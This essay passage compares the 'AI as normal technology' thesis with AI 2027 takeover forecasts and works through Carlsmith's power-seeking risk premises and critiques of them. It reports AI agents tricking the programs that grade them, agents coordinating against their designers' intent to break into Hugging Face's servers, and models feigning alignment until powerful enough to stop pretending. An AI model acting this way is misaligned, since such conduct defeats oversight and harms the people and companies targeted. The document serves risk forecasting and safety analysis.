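Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting skill, so there is no reason to think they are close to the limit of what is possible. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people's abilities come from tools and training rather than biology. Better polls improve a forecast, but they think a vast amount of extra computation adds little. Forecasting contests between AI and people can settle the disagreement.

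Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the robot is weaker against an AI that behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending. They call such deception "a mere engineering problem" and point out that developers can catch it by inspecting a model's internals and using other AIs. That is a reason for hope, but in the *AI 2027* scenario people do both and still vote to continue.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also relies on careless companies losing out to safer ones. Cruise deployed its self-driving cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record, lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that careless social media companies did not lose out in the same way, because it is hard to prove that a particular product caused a particular harm. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, though Agent-5 gets its factories through an arms race.

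Binder responds to the adoption lag by arguing that a small automated industry could outgrow the old economy without waiting for it to change. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably reply that such an industry still needs permits, suppliers and practical experience that nobody has written down. Those obstacles would certainly slow the first factories, but they would matter less for the hundredth, which could use the experience gained from the first ones.

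### Services that finish and stop

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, challenged the first claim in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, such as translating a text, designing a circuit or checking code for bugs. Each service would have a limited task and limited time and resources. Together, the services could eventually do anything people wanted from a superintelligence, including research into better services, without any single system having a long-range goal.

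A paperclip business could divide its work so that no AI system tries to make as many paperclips as possible. One service designs the machinery and hands over the drawings, another buys wire up to a fixed budget, and a person decides whether to build a second factory. The systems are also limited from outside, since an agent that would otherwise check its paperclip count forever has to stop when its computing time runs out.

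The obvious objection to Drexler's picture of separate AI services is that customers would rather hand over a whole job than connect a dozen services themselves. Developers have followed that demand, and by 2026 the same few general models were writing software, running shops and breaking into networks. Drexler's picture has been a poor forecast of what companies would sell.

The July attack on Hugging Face accidentally tested Drexler's service model as a safety design. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone on one task, roughly as a service should, but hundreds of them worked together anyway. A defender of Drexler can fairly say that these were general-purpose agents, some with days of computing time and all with a way to reach one another. But that means safety depends on enforcing limits on what agents can do, because assigning them small tasks provides very little protection by itself.

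Drexler still holds the central idea. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, a post in his newsletter AI Prospects, describes AI as already improving itself "through thousands of tools reducing friction across thousands of tasks". On this view, research can speed up enormously without any system improving itself on its own behalf. Drexler's argument therefore gives no reason to expect slow progress, and much faster research wouldn't refute it.

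### If progress stalls

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five possible futures, one of them a plateau. In the plateau scenario, developers run out of good training data, and attempts to make artificial data prove costly and ineffective. Agents do well on narrow jobs but lose track during long ones. In 2027 a leading company bets on a training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used, and gets only modest improvements.

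In the ending called "A bright winter", AI shares then crash and many start-ups fold, but the technology remains useful. Small, cheap models run on phones, doctors learn to check AI diagnoses, and by 2029 most people think of AI as one more tool. The third claim fails in the simplest way, because no system becomes capable enough to outgrow anyone. The fifth would also take longer to come true, since today's agents couldn't manage an economy of robots.

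The centre doesn't present this as the most likely future, and writes that "there is no business-as-usual scenario". In the plateau's other ending, the big training run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers strip out its safeguards. Automated attacks then overwhelm retailers, logistics networks and town governments. So AI with fairly modest abilities could still do a great deal of damage without controlling anything.

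The economist Daron Acemoglu put a number on modest effects in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took estimates that AI could affect about 20 percent of the work tasks in the American economy, that using it would pay off for about 23 percent of those within ten years, and that it would cut the cost of each such task by about 14.4 percent. The gain in productivity is then

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

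or about 0.7 percent over the whole decade. Extra investment would bring the rise in output to somewhere between 1 and 1.6 percent. An AI that does fewer than one task in 20 is in no position to run markets, and growth this slow rules out an industrial explosion before the mid-2030s.

The savings in this calculation come from early experiments in which people worked alongside chatbots. Agents that do a whole job should save more, on more tasks. If AI could affect half of all tasks, using it were profitable for half of those, and the savings doubled, the gain would be about 7 percent in ten years. Economists would consider that large, but it is tiny compared with the growth of an economy that doubles every year or two. The formula can't produce that kind of growth with any inputs, because it counts savings on existing work and leaves out new inventions and machines that build machines. It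 is a good way to estimate the effect of a better tool, but it assumes that AI will be a tool and doesn't test that assumption.

### How these accounts fared in 2026

The plateau scenario has been the least accurate so far. It predicted that progress would flatten by late 2026 and that funding for data centres would dry up. Instead, OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling faster than before, Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace by METR's estimate, and buyers were queuing for chips and electrical transformers. The scenario did correctly predict that agents would learn to trick the programs that grade them instead of mastering their tasks. A scheme to fool a grader led the July agents to Hugging Face.

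Long tasks have also become much less of an obstacle. According to Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline*, the payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 had completed a migration across 50 million lines of code in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months. Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 judgement that AI's effect on real software engineering was modest is out of date.

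People who expect AI's influence to stay bounded could answer that a code migration is unusually easy to check, because programmers can run the new code and see whether it behaves like the old. AI learns quickly where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot, as in chess. Mistakes matter more in running a shop, and all 15 businesses in Andon Labs' 77-hour test lost money.

This gap between what agents can do and what they do reliably is the part of the thesis that has held up best. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper co-written by Narayanan and Kapoor that proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 percent, the chance rises to 90 percent. A lag that has lasted for years could therefore close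 suddenly, so it may not keep adoption slow.

Adoption is harder to judge because the two sides look at different figures. A survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, yet it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI put reasoning models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users tried one on a given day, according to a September 2025 post from AI as Normal Technology. The post also withdraws an earlier claim that change feels unusually rapid because of a cognitive bias. It says the feeling has a real cause, because companies release new abilities to everybody at once and people constantly have to decide whether to use them.

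Programmers have since adopted AI far faster than factories adopted electric motors. At Google DeepMind, for example, AI writes most of the code, but people are still involved in most changes. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that human work would shift towards specifying tasks and supervising machines. However, AI laboratories are unusually keen to use AI, so Google DeepMind may show where other firms are heading or may be an exception.

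The July attack is mixed evidence on whether AI has to be granted power. Nobody granted the agents access to Hugging Face's servers, but they lost that access within days and OpenAI quarantined the model, much as one would expect from the story of the paperclip robot. The wallet incident fits that story less well, because OpenAI took months to notice that a model had failed this kind of test.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere close to self-improving AI, and of their claims, this one has held up worst. By the following May, Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) was reporting that laboratories had come close to automating their research cycle, with humans still involved for the time being. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that self-improvement wouldn't matter much, because the limits on AI's power lie outside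 the technology and no redesign can remove them. But they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself.

Narayanan has since made that concession part of his main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, he defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as his example. In 2025 the thesis was supposed to hold even if AI improved itself, so this narrows it considerably. He still holds that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), an October interview with him, takes its title from the older argument.

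### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people behind *AI 2027*. The statement lists eleven points of agreement. A few depend on the idea of "strong AGI", which it defines as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and so do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

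Both camps think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would stop being one if anybody built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed. The camps disagree about what could produce strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need long experience of the real world, which limits the pace. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland expect it soon after AI automates AI research. At the time, their median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively.

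Some forecasts shared by both camps already look too cautious. They expected AI before strong AGI to be mostly a tool, unable to work alone for long periods, and still unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. According to Towards AI, Anthropic reports that its Mythos model sped up parts of drug design about tenfold and produced strong candidates for 9 of 14 protein targets. These misses don't favour either camp, but they suggest that AI can become remarkable in some respects well before it can do everything.

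Despite their different forecasts, the two camps agree on several policies. Both consider alignment unsolved and want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose giving current AIs autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions, and they want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion. If governments and companies followed this advice, they would block most of Agent-5's route to power, whichever camp is right about timing.

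### Where the predictions differ

Williams (2026) summarizes the faster view in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*: AI automates most AI research within a few years, this quickly produces systems far more capable than any human, and those systems transform the world soon afterwards, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. Comparing this view with the bounded accounts suggests several things to watch. The dates in the table are rough.

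| What to watch | If AI's influence stays bounded | If the runaway accounts are right | When it should be clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest training runs | Gains shrink and investors pull back (the plateau only) | Gains continue or grow | 2027–2028 |
| Research speed at the leading laboratories | It levels off as experiments and human judgement hold it back | Each doubling of AI quality comes sooner than the last | 2027–2030 |
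| Errands such as booking a flight | Agents still sometimes fail in ways no travel agent would | Agents become as dependable as people | 2030–2035 |
| Forecasting elections | Trained teams with simple tools keep up | AI is clearly better | Around 2030 |
| Decisions in hospitals, courts and power grids | AI gets them slowly, after years of testing | Leaders hand them over because rivals do | Early 2030s |
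| Economic output | A few percent extra over a decade | Doubling within a few years, then faster | Mid-2030s |
| Human jobs | People still do many jobs better than AI in the 2070s | AI does nearly all of them better soon after strong AGI | 2030s |

Everyday errands are a useful test of the two camps' forecasts. Neither camp would be very surprised if agents still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029, but the *AI 2027* group thinks such flaws will probably be gone by about 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to last much longer. According to a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Coding agents came close to that standard in their own field, but the agents running shops did not.

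The table leaves out persuasion because evidence about it would do less to show which side is right. Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about persuasion if AI never learned to talk people into harming themselves, but the AI 2027 scenario only requires Agent-5 to be as persuasive as a lobbyist, so both sides could be right on this point.

Slow change over the next few years would also prove little. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that AI's effects could be gradual at first without following the path of earlier technologies, and the *AI 2027* group expects this. The speed of research is more informative, because the two sides' predictions about it should diverge before their predictions about economic statistics do. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their testing project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early warning system for agents capable enough to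 transform particular fields. If those fields hardly change in the five or ten years after agents become that capable, the obstacles outside the laboratory are as strong as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. If hospitals, banks and factories reorganise within months, the main obstacle was that AI had not been good enough.

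## How likely is the whole chain?

Research speed, everyday errands and economic output each provide evidence about one or two steps towards a takeover. But every step has to happen, so the whole chain can't be more likely than its least likely step. For three steps A, B and C, the probability is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

The second and third factors are conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Much of the dispute over forecasts of AI catastrophe is about whether people manage to treat those steps as given when they choose their numbers.

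### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He defined such a catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so people could in principle survive one. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could do with power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power.

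| Premise | Probability, if the earlier ones are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
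| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The second premise could be false if collections of specialised programs do the work instead, much as Drexler expected. Carlsmith gave the third premise only a 40 percent chance because developers might train out most unwanted power-seeking, and ordinary tests should expose many of the systems that still have it. He expected smaller accidents to come first, which would give people a chance to keep the fourth from coming true. Even a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still fall far short of the loss of all human power.

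Unlike the paperclip story, Carlsmith's chain doesn't require an intelligence explosion, a single dominant AI, or an AI that uses up the planet's matter. It also leaves out gradual disempowerment by AIs that never seek power. His 5 percent is therefore not an estimate for the paperclip story or for gradual disempowerment.

### How far the answer moves

Doubling the third figure to 80 percent doubles the result, to 10.3 percent. Cutting the fifth from 40 percent to 5 percent lowers the result to 0.6 percent. Small errors also add up if they all go in the same direction. Raising every figure by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100, gives 12.7 percent, and lowering every figure by ten points gives 1.6 percent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values, he got answers from about 1 to 40 percent.

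By late 2026, AI agents could break into well-protected test networks, and companies were competing to sell agents. Someone might reasonably treat the first two premises as already true, which would raise the result to 9.9 percent if the other four figures stayed the same. Those figures might change, though, because Carlsmith was allowing for up to fifty years of work on alignment, and systems that arrive early leave less time for it.

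In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10 percent, and he explained why in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. His earlier estimates of a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and a 65 percent chance that the systems would exist implied that, once they existed, he would be about 92 percent confident of safety. When he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that confidence would suggest.

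Carlsmith admits that someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't think a crash is more likely because they know they'll panic on the plane. He trusts his future self more than he would trust that panic, because by then he will have seen the systems. He also concedes that he may have been wrong in 2021, without having learned much since.

### Do long chains make disasters look unlikely?

Nate Soares thought 5 percent was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he objected to the method as well as the numbers. People who want to seem reasonable tend to give an uncertain step a probability of about 50 percent, so the answer depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. Six such steps give 1.6 percent, while three give 12.5 percent.

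Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who estimated Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination by dividing the contest into stages. In a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky guesses that Silver judged the later stages using his original beliefs about Trump, when he should have imagined what he would believe after Trump had won all the earlier ones.

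A simple case shows how large this error can be. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless. In a careless world, each of six safeguards fails with probability 0.9, and in a careful world each fails with probability 0.1. Anyone who doesn't know which world they are in should give each safeguard a 50 percent chance of failing. Multiplying six of those gives 1.6 percent, but the true probability that all six fail is

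0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.27.

The first failure is a strong sign that the world is careless, so the second safeguard then has an 82 percent chance of failing. If it fails too, the third has an 89 percent chance of failing. Multiplying the conditional probabilities is still correct, but it is a mistake to use 50 percent for all of them.

Carlsmith knew about the problem and tried the argument again with three premises, giving them 65, 35 and 20 percent. These multiply to 4.6 percent, almost the same as before, though he warned that he was already used to thinking in terms of six. Soares got 77 percent from the three premises and 69 percent from the six. Using six premises instead of three lowered Soares's estimate by 8 points, but he and Carlsmith were about 70 points apart, so their disagreement was mostly about AI rather than how to divide the argument.

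Soares also suggested multiplying the probabilities of the conditions for survival instead of those for catastrophe. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and take it seriously. Probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent each sound moderate, but together they give a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three conditions. For example, a capable field might solve a fairly easy problem in less than twenty years. Soares's calculation depends on every condition being necessary, and so does Carlsmith's own.

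He also defended breaking arguments into steps. In a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he pointed out that a claim can hide how many things it requires if it isn't broken down. His example in the exchange with Soares was a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. That prediction requires several unlikely events, so it is right to multiply their probabilities.

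Counting alternative routes can produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5 percent chance, give a 40 percent chance that at least one occurs. But if all ten require an AI with the goal of taking over, and there is only a 5 percent chance that anyone builds one, the total can't be more than 5 percent. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy.

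Another post there, *Dissolving AI risk*, tries to account for uncertainty about every step. It simulates many combinations of probabilities and finds that a third of them put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI below 1 percent, while about 8 percent of them put it above 35 percent. Its main estimate, 1.6 percent, is the geometric mean, a kind of average that gives little weight to a few very high values. A critic questioned whether that average is the right probability to use.

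The geometric mean understates the overall danger for someone deciding how to bet. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 50 percent. The geometric mean is about 7 percent, but the overall chance of catastrophe is 25.5 percent. The lower figure describes a typical possibility, but much of the danger comes from the worst ones.

### Steps that a story can hide

Each detail added to a scenario may make it easier to picture and believe, but can only lower the probability that events will go exactly that way. If a scenario depends on twenty details and each has a 90 percent chance of being right, all twenty will be right only 12 percent of the time. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go". He also noted that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI.

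Thorstad thinks the argument skips a step, because showing that training often goes slightly wrong doesn't show that it will go wrong badly enough for an AI to overthrow humanity. An AI that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity. To do that, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing power, or want something else so much that their losing power hardly mattered.

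Overlooking the difference can change the answer a lot. Suppose someone gives the third premise 90 percent because nearly every AI will be misaligned in some way, but estimates the later premises for a ruthless AI. With Carlsmith's other numbers, the total is 11.6 percent. If only one misaligned system in five is ruthless, the total should be 2.3 percent.

Carlsmith's wording avoids part of this problem. His third premise covers only systems that would seek power, not every kind of misalignment, and his fifth separately covers whether the damage grows into a complete loss of human power. Thorstad asks for evidence that a wide range of agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree, but Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some systems seek it. For example, if 200 independently trained systems each had a 1 percent chance of having takeover as a goal, there would be an 87 percent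 chance that at least one did.

If only one AI system in 200 sought a takeover, the other 199 might help people stop it. The fifth premise is therefore harder to defend when fewer AIs seek a takeover, unless those that do are far more capable than the rest. Thorstad is right that the later figures need their own evidence.

According to Carlsmith's 2023 essay, Thorstad also gave a probability, 0.00002 percent, or one in five million, and later called it too generous. Carlsmith replied that such a low estimate requires great confidence about what future evidence will show. If your beliefs are consistent, you can't give more than a 1 in x chance that your probability will one day be x times as high. Someone starting at one in five million must therefore be at least 99.99 percent sure that no future evidence will bring them to 0.2 percent, however impressive AI becomes or however many experts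 start to worry.

This is a good test of whether people mean their tiny numbers, but Carlsmith doesn't think it should be applied too strictly. Nobody has carefully worked out the probability of an absurd event, such as the next president being a potato, so moving from one tiny probability to another doesn't show that you have reasoned badly. Thorstad also doubts that estimating AI risk makes methodological sense. If he is right, high estimates are no better founded than low ones.

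### Where one barrier stops several routes

Sienicki and Sienicki's paper is a failure-mode analysis, a study of how something could go wrong and what might stop it at each point. It doesn't estimate the chain's probability. On their main route to a catastrophe, an AI causes serious harm in the real world, the harm spreads widely, and attempts to stop it fail. The harm then becomes a disaster for civilisation, and people can't preserve or rebuild what they need. Evidence for one step doesn't establish the next. For example, a financial collapse or even a regional war would leave most people alive and able to recover.

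The paper lists six conditions for an AI acting on its own: capability, autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence, strategic skill and weak safeguards. The July 2026 agents met several of these but fell short on persistence, since they lost access to Hugging Face within days. Agents that could keep themselves running elsewhere would have been much harder to deal with.

Some dangers don't depend on every item on the list. A person could use an obedient AI to cause a disaster, in which case the AI would need little autonomy and better alignment wouldn't help. Competition could also push companies into careless decisions without any AI planning ahead. So blocking one route doesn't lower the total risk much if another remains open. The table compares some possible barriers across three routes described earlier.

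| Barrier | An AI escapes and steals resources | People hand power to a misaligned AI | People lose influence gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict limits on access | Can stop it early | Does little, because the owners grant access | Does little |
| A reliable test for harmful goals | Can stop it before release | Can stop it before the handover | Does little if every AI follows orders |
| The ability to run services without AI | Makes it easier to shut the AI down | Keeps dismissal possible | Keeps people needed |
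| An enforced agreement to slow down | Gives defenders time | Weakens the argument that rivals will win | Reduces pressure to automate |

The last two help on all three routes, which is a reason to value them even if nobody knows which route is most likely. If each route has its own barrier, and each barrier independently fails 10 percent of the time, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one route opens. A single barrier that blocks all three routes and also fails 10 percent of the time lowers that chance to 10 percent, but its failure opens all three at once.

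Sienicki and Sienicki warn about a similar dependence between prevention and recovery, since the same institutions and infrastructure may be responsible for both. A government that relied on a compromised AI to detect an attack might also need it to restore electricity afterwards. Treating prevention and recovery as independent safeguards would therefore overstate how safe people are.

### What the forecasters were asked

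Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, how likely Carlsmith's premises were. Carlsmith reported their figures from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Soares's figures come from his comments on the report.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Soares |
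|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems possible | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| 5. Nearly all people lose power | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| 6. An existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four gives a 10 percent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by their figures and 14 percent by his. They disagreed much more about whether such a disaster would lead to a complete loss of human power. Carlsmith put the chance of that at 40 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 5 percent.

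Soares gave this step 95 percent, partly because he thought few AIs would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but incapable of killing everyone. He also expected people to waste any warning they got. He pointed out that the coronavirus pandemic cost trillions and governments still hadn't stopped research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but thought that if an AI killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, there would be research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that continued the research. Soares agreed that this might be enough, but thought such a narrow escape unlikely.

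The superforecasters' low figure for the sixth premise reflects judgments about values as much as facts. They may have thought that a world run by AIs could still turn out well, or that losing power wouldn't destroy humanity's potential. Their figures give a 0.5 percent chance that nearly everyone loses power, more than twice the chance of an existential catastrophe, while the two chances are almost equal in Carlsmith's estimates.

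When asked directly about the whole chain, the superforecasters answered 1 percent, five times the product of their figures for the separate steps. The multiple-stage fallacy would produce such a gap, but so could multiplying medians. Each figure is the median, or middle answer, of a group, and the product of those medians doesn't generally equal the median of the individual forecasters' products.

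Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly after seeing the results, because he didn't find most of the written arguments persuasive and because superforecasters have less of a track record on questions that take decades to settle.

Other forecasts ask about different events and periods, so their percentages can't go on one scale.

| Who | When | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
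| Carlsmith | May 2022 | An existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | Above 10% |
| Soares | After Carlsmith's 2021 report | The same, using three premises | 77%, which he thought a little low |
| Superforecasters | May 2023 | The same, asked directly | 1% |
| Superforecasters | The same project | An existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, if human-level AI arrives by 2070 | 6% |
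| 11 people sceptical of AI risk | April–May 2023 | AI causing a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction within 1,000 years | 30% (median) |
| 11 people concerned about it | April–May 2023 | The same | 40% (median) |

The last two rows come from *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute chose the two groups because they disagreed strongly about the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. But they gave similar answers to a question that covered a thousand years and included outcomes short of extinction. Some people who seem relaxed about AI may therefore expect serious trouble, but much later or in a milder form.

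Even the meaning of "existential risk" varies. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc discusses an argument that covers the next few thousand years and counts a drastic fall in the human population as well as extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes: the death of every human being, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of influence in which people might still live comfortably.

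Estimating the probability of one outcome from that of another requires a further assumption. Greenblatt, for instance, guessed that an AI takeover would have a 25 percent chance of causing extinction. Someone who accepts that guess and puts the chance of a takeover at 10 percent should put the chance of extinction from a takeover at 2.5 percent. The same person could consistently think gradual disempowerment is much more likely than either a takeover or extinction from one.

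All the forecasts in the table were also made before the 2026 evidence on faster AI research and agents breaking into real companies. That evidence is relevant mainly to the first four premises, which the superforecasters already thought fairly likely compared with the fifth. Forecasters would need to see how governments and companies respond when an AI does far more damage than the July agents did to learn much about the fifth premise.
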